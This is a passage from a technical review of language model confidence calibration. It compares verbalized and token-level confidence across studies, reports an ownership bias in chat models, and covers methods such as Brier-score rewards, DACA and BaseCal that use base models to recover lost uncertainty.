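The stated probability was better calibrated in 12 of the 15 cases, but the gains outside TriviaQA were mostly small. Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, helped much more. With this prompt, GPT-4's ECE fell to 0.056 on SciQ and 0.198 on TruthfulQA. Tian and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Asking the models to reason step by step first didn't help.

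They also had models state their confidence in phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely". One version converted each phrase to a number using a survey of 123 people. Another used the model's actual accuracy when it chose that phrase on other questions, which brought GPT-4's ECE on TruthfulQA down to 0.082. This second version needs questions with known answers, so it is partly a correction applied afterwards, like a fitted temperature.

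Sampled confidence was a fairly weak baseline. With ten samples, an answer often gets a confidence of exactly 100%, which no temperature can lower. This probably explains why fitting a temperature reduced GPT-4's ECE on TruthfulQA only from 0.445 to 0.334 for sampled confidence, but from 0.350 to 0.156 for stated confidence. For the Claude models, Tian and colleagues also used a default sampling setting that discards less likely tokens, which makes samples agree more often.

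Llama 2's stated probabilities had a lower ECE on all three sets but were worse at picking out the right answers on two of them, as measured by selective accuracy. This is the accuracy of the most confident answers, averaged over every possible confidence cut-off. It fell from 0.865 to 0.793 on TriviaQA and from 0.707 to 0.648 on SciQ, but rose from 0.407 to 0.502 on TruthfulQA. Unlike AUROC, selective accuracy also depends on how many answers are right, so it isn't a pure test of discrimination.

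In the study, asking a chat model for its confidence often gave better calibrated figures than estimating that confidence by sampling from the model. But the base models were not asked to state their confidence, so the study does not show that post-training left the calibration of stated confidence intact.

### Asking about every option

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked both base and chat models to rate their confidence in each of the four options for every MMLU question, presenting one option at a time as the answer. They measured confidence with P(True), a percentage and a seven-step scale of phrases. The table shows the ECE for the base model with a plain prompt and the chat model with its template.

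| Model | P(True), base | P(True), chat | Percentage, base | Percentage, chat | Phrase, base | Phrase, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.233 | 0.348 | 0.513 | 0.316 | 0.441 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.113 | 0.173 | 0.414 | 0.275 | 0.451 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.214 | 0.454 | 0.654 | 0.412 | 0.545 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.194 | 0.404 | 0.676 | 0.359 | 0.567 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.655 | 0.456 | 0.713 | 0.345 | 0.548 |
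| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.318 | 0.521 | 0.677 | 0.336 | 0.456 |

The chat model is worse in all 18 comparisons, and still worse in all 18 when both models get the plain prompt. On average, most of the increase in ECE appears without the template, but Llama 3.1 70B is an exception. Its ECE for percentages rose from 0.173 to only 0.214 on the plain prompt, then to 0.414 with the template. Someone who compared only 0.173 and 0.414 would blame post-training for a change that mostly came with the prompt format.

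The base models' stated percentages were also poor. A model that answered "25%" every time would have an ECE of zero, because one option in four is correct, and a Brier score of 0.1875. Llama 3.1 70B was the only base model whose percentages had a lower Brier score than that, and no chat model's did. A base model can therefore be well calibrated in its token probabilities but badly calibrated in the percentages it states, perhaps because it has had little training in giving them.

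### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Tian and colleagues compared two measures of confidence in the same chat model, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared one measure in a base model and its chat model. The two findings could both be right if post-training harms token-level and verbalized confidence, but harms token-level confidence more.

They also asked about different answers. Tian and colleagues asked only about the answer the model gave, whereas three quarters of the answers in the later study are wrong by design. A constructed example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions and states 90% confidence in its own answer, but when someone presents any other option, it states 60%. Scored on its own answers, its ECE is 0.10. The other three options share the remaining 20% of correct answers, so each is right about 6.7% of the time, and the ECE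 over all four options is

$$0.25 \times |0.90 - 0.80| + 0.75 \times |0.60 - 0.067| \approx 0.425.$$

The model would look tolerable in one study and terrible in the other.

The real models behaved somewhat like this. In the chat condition, their confidence in the four options of one question added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method. That averages 50% to 79% per option, though only 25% of the options are correct. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, so this gap alone makes ECE at least 0.25 to 0.54, depending on the method. The four-guess prompt from 2023 may have worked well because it made the model consider the alternatives together.

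The effect can be roughly estimated for one model, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, because Tan and colleagues also asked it to state its confidence on MMLU, but only in its own answers. Its ECE was 0.201, compared with 0.513 in the four-option test. Tan and colleagues' prompt gives the question and the answer together, apparently in the user's turn. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the answer in the user's turn, the ECE was 0.437, so the position of the answer explains only a small part of the difference.

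Most of the rest probably comes from asking about all four options, though the studies also obtained the percentage differently. Tan and colleagues used the number the model wrote. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the permitted reply with the highest probability, after correcting for how likely each reply was without the question. This method can get a percentage from a base model that doesn't follow instructions well, but it may not be the number a user would see.

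Asking about all four options can explain why the errors are so large, but not why they grew after post-training, since both models took the same test. It also makes the growth harder to interpret. The chat model may have become more confident in its own answers, or more willing to endorse any answer it is shown. Only the first change would make it more confident in its own false answers.

### When a model judges only its own answers

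Tan and colleagues mainly study a way to correct a chat model using its base model, but they report verbalized confidence as a baseline. The table compares the ECE of verbalized and token-level confidence for three chat models. The first four question sets require free-form answers.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B, token | Llama 3.1 8B, stated | Qwen2.5 7B, token | Qwen2.5 7B, stated | Olmo 2 7B, token | Olmo 2 7B, stated |
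|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.177 | 0.341 | 0.289 | 0.212 | 0.205 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.269 | 0.556 | 0.472 | 0.440 | 0.203 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.357 | 0.449 | 0.398 | 0.364 | 0.254 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.360 | 0.601 | 0.480 | 0.446 | 0.296 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.201 | 0.257 | 0.197 | 0.247 | 0.153 |

Verbalized confidence has the lower ECE in 13 of the 15 cases, so the 2023 finding roughly holds for these newer, smaller models. Both exceptions are for Llama, where verbalized confidence nearly ties on TriviaQA and is clearly worse on MMLU.

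Token-level confidence is a weak baseline here, though, because it is averaged over all the tokens in an answer, and the later tokens of a name are often easy to predict once the model has written the first. The average can therefore be high even when the first token had a low probability. Verbalized confidence is also still poorly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.29 compared with 0.37 for token-level confidence.

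Evidence conflicts on which stage of post-training changes verbalized confidence. Leng and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuned models gave a range of confidence scores for their own answers, while preference-trained versions mostly gave scores near the top. They traced overconfidence to reward models that favour high stated scores. In their experiments, standard PPO generally worsened both calibration and discrimination relative to the starting model.

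Tan and colleagues, however, found the opposite for Olmo 2 7B on TriviaQA. The ECE of its verbalized confidence fell from 0.300 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.227 after DPO and 0.205 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Over the same stages, the ECE of its token-level confidence rose from 0.163 to 0.196 and then 0.212. They attribute the supervised fine-tuned model's poor verbalized calibration to its weaker ability to follow instructions. Calibration can therefore improve for one kind of confidence while it worsens for the other, so a measurement of one can't replace a measurement of the other.

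### Poor calibration and useful ranking

Stated confidence can be badly calibrated and still informative. If a model's stated confidence were 95% whenever it was right and 90% whenever it was wrong, and it was right half the time, it would be hugely overconfident. But the AUROC of its stated confidence would be 1, because anyone who knew the pattern could identify every error.

Real models fall well short of this. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an ECE between 0.16 and 0.27 for the verbalized confidence of four models. The researchers applied isotonic calibration, which uses known answers to replace each stated confidence level with a new one, without reversing the order of any two levels. This cut the ECE to between 0.005 and 0.032.

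After the repair, the verbalized confidence figures were right on average but still did little to show which answers were wrong. Their AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.60, while the study's other measure of confidence, which had gone through its own calibration step, reached 0.63 to 0.75.

A model can have an AUROC of 0.60 even if it gives most of its wrong answers the higher of two confidence levels. Suppose it states either 95% or 80% confidence, and it states 95% for 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If we pair each right answer with each wrong one, the right answer has the higher confidence in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of pairs. The two tie in 56% of pairs, which count half, so the AUROC is 0.32 + 0.28 = 0.60.

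Ties in stated confidence are common because models use only a few different confidence values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examined Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and Olmo 3 7B, which reason at length before they answer. On a set of mathematics problems, the models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and their stated confidence clustered at high values even when the answer was wrong.

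In its main tests, the same study measured Qwen3 8B as released, after all its standard post-training. The model's verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.34 across eight mathematics benchmarks, and an AUROC of 0.66 and an ECE of 0.47 across eight general reasoning benchmarks, several of which consist of factual questions. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers barely changed the AUROC but raised the ECE on general reasoning to 0.52.

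Stated confidence may track accuracy even less well in longer answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) finds no correlation between stated scores and accuracy in instruction-tuned models that answer scientific questions at length. It measures the correlation across confidence levels and gives equal weight to every level that contains any answers, so a few answers at a rarely used level can affect the result a lot. But the paper also finds that the models use only a few scores, mostly high ones.

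Verbalized confidence has some connection with how a model behaves, even where it distinguishes poorly between correct and incorrect answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, it helped predict when each of the four models would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for other predictors.

### An answer in the model's own turn

A chat model's confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answers in two ways. In one, the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, and the user then asked how confident the model was that "your answer" was correct. In the other, the user supplied both the question and the answer and asked about "the answer".

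The chat models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn than when it appeared in the user's. The average difference on MMLU was 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. A sycophantic model, one that tends to agree with the user, should instead be more confident in the user's answer.

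The researchers suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. This is plausible, but they had inserted most of the MMLU answers that appeared in the assistant's turn, including all the options the model would not have chosen. The wording also changed along with the position of the answer, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of wording and position.

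The bias also appears outside multiple-choice questions. It was 7.5 to 19.6 points on an open-ended version of MMLU, depending on the method, and 8.0 to 10.9 points on TruthfulQA. GPT-5.2, a commercial model from OpenAI, showed a difference of 7.6 to 22.2 points on MMLU. The size of the bias varies a lot between models. When confidence was stated as a percentage on MMLU, the bias was 35 points in Qwen3 30B and only 1.5 in Llama 3.1 70B.

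Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend putting the model's answer in the user's turn before asking about it. On average, doing so lowered the chat models' ECE from 0.288 to 0.190 for P(True), from 0.608 to 0.429 for percentages and from 0.501 to 0.240 for phrases. The base models' averages were 0.096, 0.393 and 0.340, so the chat models became better calibrated than the base models only when they expressed confidence in phrases.

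Comparisons of base and chat models should also control for where the answer appears. The usual chat format puts the answer in the model's own turn, which adds confidence for a reason unrelated to the question. A base model under a plain prompt has no such turn. Asking both models, in the same words, about an answer that someone else supplies removes most of this difference.

It is less clear whether moving the answer improves discrimination. Lowering every confidence score equally would leave the ranking of the answers, and therefore discrimination, unchanged. The researchers' plots suggest that the drop is uneven, since one cluster of wrong answers has confidence near zero in the user's turn but up to 60% in the assistant's, but they don't report AUROC.

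### Training a model to state its uncertainty

Ordinary post-training gives a model little reason to state its confidence accurately. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the number the model states afterwards makes no difference. Several recent methods add a penalty based on the Brier score, including *RL-ARC* (2026), which also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. With $z$ for correctness and $c$ for the stated confidence, a common form of the reward is

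$$R = z - (c - z)^2.$$

The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right, $q$. That expected reward is $q^2$, which grows with accuracy, so the model can't gain by giving bad answers and reporting low confidence in them.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model on factual reasoning tasks with a reward of $2c - c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, which is the same formula written out. The ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy stayed about level (34.5% before, 35.8% after). A model with the same final accuracy that always stated 35.8% would have a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained model had learned to state different confidence for right and wrong answers, not just lower confidence for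 every answer.

The researchers argue that the training brought out a signal that was already in the model. They applied the logit lens to the internal state from which the model writes its confidence. Before training, this state produced high confidence figures for both right and wrong answers, but after training it produced low figures for many of the wrong ones. This fits their explanation, but the model could also have learned during training which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

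Such training doesn't always work this well. A model learns only from the figures it actually states, so if it almost never says "30%", it gets almost no feedback on saying it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* makes this exact. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of stating the figure $c_i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for stating it and $J$ the average expected reward over all figures. The gradient for the score that determines $\pi_i$ is

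$$\pi_i (u_i - J).$$

A confidence figure that the model states once in a thousand responses gets an update about a thousand times weaker than its reward advantage alone would produce.

The effect appeared when the study trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics with the reward above. Accuracy on MinervaMath, a hard benchmark, was 39.1% lower than on the easier MATH-500, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also finds that reasoning models keep using a few confidence values for both right and wrong answers, even after such training. It proposes a confidence output that training can adjust directly, instead of one the model writes as text.

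The Qwen3 study's remedy is to add supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 responses and set each response's target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that response's own score, which was 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 were right, the right ones got a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target across all 50 was still 0.6. They also balanced the training data so that every target value appeared equally often.

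| Qwen3 8B | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, general | ECE, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Supervised stage only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The two stages together gave the best results, but AUROC rose less on the general benchmarks, which were unlike the training problems. On those benchmarks, the supervised stage alone nearly halved the ECE but lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. ECE isn't enough by itself, because the model's confidence became closer to its accuracy on average but worse at identifying errors. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning, likewise warns that methods that improve only one of these measures can harm the other.

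*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning left Gemma 3 4B stating only 5% or 95% confidence. The paper treats the result as a binary classifier rather than a calibrated probability estimate. Such a model could be useful for flagging doubtful answers, but it can't express intermediate confidence.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. The reward penalised wrong answers more when they lacked the marker. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%. Better formatting may explain much of that gain, because the share of responses that ended with a properly formatted answer rose from 59% to nearly 100%.

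This training makes a model's stated confidence more useful to an auditor because it can help predict whether an answer is wrong. But the stated confidence is a product of post-training, so it may not show how much probability the base model gave that answer.

### When token-level and verbalized confidence differ

Suppose a chat model gives a false answer with a token-level confidence of 97% and, when asked, states a confidence of 60%. The gap alone doesn't show that the model's real confidence was 60% and that post-training hid that uncertainty, because the model may state 60% for most questions of that kind, whether its answers are right or wrong.

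The auditor can check whether low stated confidence signals an error by using similar questions with known answers. Suppose the model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and states 60% confidence or less for 20% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. That is 60 wrong answers and 35 right ones, so an answer with a low figure has a 63% chance of being wrong, compared with 30% for all answers. If the model instead states low figures for 15% of its right answers, that is 60 wrong answers and 105 right ones, and the chance of an error is only 36%. If the model stated only two different figures, AUROC would be 0.575 in the first case and 0.525 in the second. Both are weak, so a low AUROC alone doesn't tell the auditor how strongly a low figure indicates an error.

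Low stated confidence may also reflect doubt about the type of question rather than the particular answer. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 used much less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other two sets, possibly because it recognised questions designed to mislead.

Also asking the model about the true answer, in the same format, helps to separate these possibilities. If the model gives 60% to both the falsehood and the truth, it has shown general doubt but no preference for the truth. If it gives 60% to the falsehood and 85% to the truth, it has rated the truth as more likely than the answer it asserted, which is much better evidence that the assertion misrepresents what the model can tell. The auditor should put both answers in the user's turn, because otherwise the ownership bias would favour whichever answer the model had given.

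Even a clear contradiction wouldn't show that post-training caused it, because the base model may have a similar gap. Base models' stated percentages matched their accuracy poorly on MMLU. To attribute the gap to post-training, the auditor needs both kinds of confidence from both models.

The absence of a gap is even weaker evidence. A chat model that assigns a falsehood a token probability of 97% and then states 95% confidence in it may have no doubt about it, or it may state 95% for nearly everything. Before Guo and colleagues trained their model to report its confidence, it stated more than 70% confidence for 88.6% of its wrong answers. After training, that share fell to 3.9%, although the model answered about as many questions correctly.

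## Can the lost uncertainty be recovered from the base model or from inside the chat model?

A chat model's stated confidence only weakly predicts which of its answers are wrong. Someone with access to the weights can instead rescale the chat model's token probabilities, compute the probability the base model assigns to the chat model's answer, or examine the chat model's internal states.

How much uncertainty these methods recover depends on the kind of answer. Using the base model's probabilities removes most of the calibration error on some sets of short factual questions and about half of it on others, but works badly when the chat model reasons at length before answering. Chat models also retain internal information about what is true, but there is less evidence that they retain uncertainty about particular answers.

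### Fitting a temperature

Temperature scaling corrects a chat model with a single temperature, written $\tau$ here. To choose it, researchers take $N$ questions with known answers and minimise the average negative log probability of the right answer:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau > 0} \; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n, \tau).$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that, at the best temperature, the average score of the right answers equals the average score of answers sampled from the rescaled model. An overconfident model's samples score higher on average than the right answers, so $\tau$ rises until the two averages match.

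Temperature can undo sharpening but not a change in how the answers rank, so the corrected figure can mislead. Suppose the base model gives answer A 60% and answer B 40%, while the chat model gives B 95%. Raising $\tau$ lowers B towards 50% but never below it. The corrected figure for B might be 55%, which could be mistaken for a slight preference for B inherited from the base model, even though the base model preferred A.

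The temperature also depends on the questions used to fit it. Tan and colleagues fitted a temperature for Llama 3.1 8B on each of four sets of factual questions, then tested it on the other three. ECE averaged 0.089 higher on those sets than on the one used for fitting. They attribute this to differences in accuracy between the sets, since a temperature fitted to questions the model mostly gets right leaves it overconfident on harder ones.

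Fitting the temperature on general chat data doesn't solve this. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried it in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, using a set of instructions and high-quality answers. A single temperature barely helped, probably because most words in a reply don't state facts, and a temperature that suits ordinary words does little for names and dates. They instead add a small network that predicts a separate temperature for each token from the chat model's final hidden state. The table gives the ECE for Llama 2 Chat 7B.

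| Questions | No correction | One temperature | One temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |

The extra network learns to flatten the probabilities wherever the chat model's preferred token differs from the one in the example answer. To do this, it has to predict from the hidden state where the chat model tends to go wrong. Its success suggests that the hidden state contains some information about errors that is missing from the output probabilities.

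The Brier scores, where lower is better, suggest that the correction mostly lowers confidence on all answers and does much less to separate right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU, the corrected model scores 0.227, while a model with the same accuracy that always stated 47.4% confidence would score 0.249. On TruthfulQA, the corrected model scores 0.264, which is worse than the 0.218 for a constant confidence of 32.2%.

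### Matching the base model's confidence

If the base model is well calibrated, its confidence can replace the known answers as a target. The obvious method is to choose the $\tau$ that minimizes the KL divergence between the chat model's probabilities and the base model's. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, found that this can make chat models clearly underconfident. They traced the problem to questions on which the two models prefer different answers.

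In the example with answers A and B, the base model gives B 40%, so 40% is the target for the chat model's preferred answer. Raising $\tau$ moves that answer's probability closer to the target but can't take it below 50%, so the best fit is an infinitely large $\tau$. Every such question therefore pulls the shared temperature upwards.

Luo and colleagues state as a theorem that, for any number of options $k$, the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the chat model's favourite a probability below $1/k$. This is true for two options but not always for three or more. Suppose the chat model scores A slightly above B and both far above C, while the base model gives A 30% and B 70%. A's probability is below one third, but a finite temperature is still best because it keeps C unlikely. The best temperature is infinite only if the average of the chat model's scores, weighted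 by the base model's probabilities, is no higher than their unweighted average.

A high temperature leads to underconfidence because post-training usually makes a model more accurate. When the two models disagree, the base model's low probability for the chat model's answer does not reflect that gain in accuracy.

Their method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), drops those questions from the fit. Its loss for one question is

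$$\mathcal{L}(\tau; x) = \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_{\text{base}} = \hat{y}_{\text{chat}}\} \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(x) \log \frac{p_i(x)}{\sigma_i(g(x)/\tau)},$$

where $p_i$ is the base model's probability for option $i$, $g(x)$ contains the chat model's scores and $\sigma_i(g(x)/\tau)$ is its rescaled probability for that option. The first factor is 1 if both models choose the same answer and 0 otherwise.

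A hypothetical example shows how much this helps. Suppose that on 100 questions with two options each, the base model always has 60% confidence and gets 60 right, while the chat model always has 90% confidence. They agree on 80 questions and get 54 of those right. Of the other 20, the chat model gets 14 right and the base model gets 6. The chat model's accuracy is therefore 68%.

Matching the base model on all 100 questions gives the chat model a confidence of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%, with $\tau$ at about 9.1. DACA uses only the 80 agreements, which puts $\tau$ at about 5.4 and confidence at 60%, closer to 68% but still too low. Answers are more likely to be right when the two models agree, so the base model is right on 67.5% of those 80 questions, but its 60% confidence doesn't reflect that.

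In real tests, Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 MMLU subjects. The table gives the average ECE.

| Chat model | No correction | DACA | Temperature fitted on known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

DACA does about as well as a temperature fitted on known answers. The comparison slightly favors DACA, because the known-answer temperature was fitted on few validation questions per subject.

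It also works for open-ended questions if both models judge whether the chat model's answer is correct, as in P(True). Agreement then means that both output yes or both output no. On TruthfulQA, this lowered the ECE of the 32B Qwen2.5 chat model from 0.310 to 0.052.

DACA learns the temperature from questions where the base and chat models agree, then applies it to all the others. This limits its use for tracing falsehoods, because the questions where the models disagree are the ones where post-training may have introduced an error. On those questions, the corrected confidence has no support from the base model.

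Good calibration after DACA also doesn't show that the chat model's own uncertainty has been recovered. The researchers used DACA to correct the confidence of GPT-4o, whose base model isn't public, on the medical questions in MedMCQA. GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.070 with Gemma 3 12B as the base model, to 0.080 with Llama 3 8B, and to 0.078 with Qwen2.5 7B. None of these is GPT-4o's base model, so they can't reveal that model's uncertainty. They probably show how hard the questions are for language models in general, which is enough to set a sensible overall level of confidence.

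### Having the base model score the answer

BaseCal, the method from Tan and colleagues, handles free-form answers more directly. The chat model writes an answer $y^p$ of $T$ tokens to question $x$. The base model then reads the same question and answer, and the method averages the probabilities that it gives to the chat model's tokens:

$$c_b(x, y^p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_{\text{base}}(y^p_t \mid x, y^p_{<t}).$$

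This version, BaseCal-ReEval, requires running both models. A cheaper version, BaseCal-Proj, estimates what the base model would have predicted from the chat model's own hidden states. Let $h^p_{t-1}$ be the chat model's final-layer state just before token $t$, and $h^b_{t-1}$ the base model's state at the same point in the same text. The researchers keep both models fixed and train a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ to minimise

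$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert W h^p_{t-1} + b - h^b_{t-1} \right\rVert^2.$$

To get a confidence for a new answer, they pass each mapped state through the base model's output layer to get token probabilities, then average the probabilities of the tokens the chat model wrote. Training requires questions but not their correct answers. Neither version has a model judge an answer in its own turn, so both avoid the ownership bias in stated confidence.

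The table gives the ECE for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives it with a temperature fitted on known answers from the same set.

| Questions | Chat model | Base model scores the answer | Projection | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.209 | 0.093 |
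| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

BaseCal removes most of the calibration error on TriviaQA and MMLU but only about half of it on the other three datasets. The results are similar for the 7B chat models from Qwen2.5 and Olmo 2. Larger models do better. On TriviaQA, scoring with the base model lowered ECE from 0.341 to 0.112 for the 7B Qwen2.5 model and from 0.209 to 0.044 for the 72B one.

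The averaging may explain part of the remaining error. Suppose the chat model answers with a two-token name, and the base model gives the first token a probability of 30% and the second, given the first, 98%. The base model's probability for the whole name is about 29%, but the average of the two is 64%. That average would look well calibrated on an easy set where about 64% of such answers are right, but would be far too high on a harder set. A temperature fitted on known answers avoids this because it adjusts to the accuracy on that set.

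A single score from the base model also can't show whether post-training introduced a falsehood, because the answer depends on how likely the base model found the true answer. Average token probabilities can give the true answer a higher score than the false one even when the base model finds it less likely overall, so an auditor should compare the probabilities of whole answers in similar wording.

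Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training doesn't entirely destroy calibration information, because a linear projection can recover it from the chat model's states. The projection also works on question sets it wasn't trained on. For Llama 3.1 8B, its ECE on those sets was practically the same as on the one it was trained on.

However, the map might learn to predict a base model's confidence from the text, instead of reading out uncertainty that remains in the chat model. This is possible because the final hidden state summarises the whole text so far, and the map for Llama 3.1 8B has about 17 million parameters. The GPT-4o result makes this a realistic worry. One check would be to train the same kind of map from the states of an unrelated chat model. If that worked equally well, the recovered confidence wouldn't be specific to this chat model.

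The choice of map matters too. Replacing the linear map with a three-layer network lowered the average ECE from 0.138 to 0.123 across three sets of questions, but some individual results got worse. On TriviaQA, Qwen's ECE fell from 0.139 to 0.050, while Llama's rose from 0.039 to 0.153.

### More evidence on the stages of post-training

The papers on both methods report calibration figures for each stage of post-training, which help show where the overconfidence comes from. Luo and colleagues tested models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1 8B. On MedMCQA, ECE was 0.149 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after the final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

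Tan and colleagues plotted confidence against accuracy on TriviaQA for the Olmo 2 7B base model and its three later checkpoints. The base model was the best calibrated of the four. In the token-level figures for these checkpoints, DPO and reinforcement learning added little to the error already present after supervised fine-tuning.

DPO therefore worsened calibration a lot in one lineage and a little in the other. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks did little further harm in either. This is the most direct evidence so far on the effect of that reinforcement learning, but it comes from a model that DPO had already made overconfident, and both lineages come from the same institute.

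### Why the repair fails for reasoning models

These results come from chat models that answer briefly. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tried the same idea on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which reason at length before they answer. They had each base model score the chat model's final answer alone, and then the full response with the reasoning. For comparison, they measured how often 100 further samples agreed with the answer.

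Agreement among samples was far more informative. For Qwen3 8B, its AUROC averaged 0.81 over five sets of questions. The base model's scores had an AUROC of 0.48 for the answer alone, no better than chance, and 0.37 for the full response. The table shows results for each set, averaged over the five models. The ECE here is a variant that gives more weight to large gaps, so its values aren't directly comparable with the figures above.

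| Questions | Chat accuracy | Answer alone, ECE | Answer alone, Brier | Full response, AUROC | 100 samples, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.911 | 0.807 | 0.732 | 0.385 | 0.795 |
| PolyMath | 0.850 | 0.675 | 0.581 | 0.353 | 0.903 |
| SciQ | 0.606 | 0.608 | 0.595 | 0.418 | 0.817 |
| TriviaQA | 0.494 | 0.479 | 0.469 | 0.357 | 0.894 |
| WebQuestions | 0.376 | 0.346 | 0.352 | 0.429 | 0.718 |

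The chat models' accuracy helps explain the base models' calibration errors. If a base model gave every answer a probability of zero, its ECE and Brier score would both about equal the chat model's accuracy, and on SciQ they nearly do. On GSM8K, the chat models are right 91% of the time, so overconfidence could account for an error of only about 0.09. The base models must have given these mostly correct answers very low probabilities. The TriviaQA and WebQuestions figures fit this explanation but don't prove it.

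Unfamiliar style is a likely cause. The prompt tells the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a special box, so an immediate answer is unlikely text, whether or not it is true. Tan and colleagues got an ECE of 0.112 on TriviaQA when a Qwen2.5 base model scored shorter answers, so the questions themselves aren't the problem.

On the mathematics sets, the missing reasoning probably matters too. A base model that can't work out a problem in one step will assign the right answer a low probability. This reflects the difficulty of answering immediately, and the model may well have been able to solve the problem with some working.

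Including the reasoning raises the base model's scores, but the scores then mostly measure how predictable the reasoning is as text. Responses to the factual questions averaged between about 530 and 1,740 tokens, and only a few of those tokens are the answer. In a 1,000-token response with a five-token answer, lowering the probability of the answer tokens from 90% to 10% would change the average token probability by 0.004.

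This could also explain why the AUROC is below 0.5, meaning the base model tends to assign higher probability to responses with wrong answers. A model that is stuck may repeat itself, and repetition is easy to predict. Zollo and colleagues don't test this explanation. Reversing the ranking would raise the AUROC for Qwen3 8B to only 0.63, well below that of sampling.

WebQuestions is an exception on ECE, which was lower when scoring the full response than when sampling (0.136 against 0.204). But the Brier score for full-response scoring, 0.240, is slightly worse than a constant confidence of 37.6% would achieve, so the scores contain little useful information about individual answers.

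The failure is good evidence against using average token probabilities for long reasoning, but much weaker evidence that the base models lack useful uncertainty about the answers. A fairer test would reduce the chat model's final answer to a short phrase and show it to the base model alongside alternative answers in the same form, in a prompt that includes worked examples. For mathematics, the base model would also need to reason, and base models tend to be underconfident when they reason.

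Short answers don't guarantee a useful token probability either. *Resisting Correction* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.035) between the top token's probability and correctness in the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, over 2,000 samples. The paper concludes that token probabilities in models of this size contain no useful signal, which is too general because Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration in even smaller base models when they sampled whole answers and grouped them by meaning.

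The success of sampling is also encouraging because it means the reasoning models' behaviour retained a good deal of uncertainty after post-training. Some post-trained models give nearly the same reply every time, but these models' answers to the same question still varied more when they were wrong.

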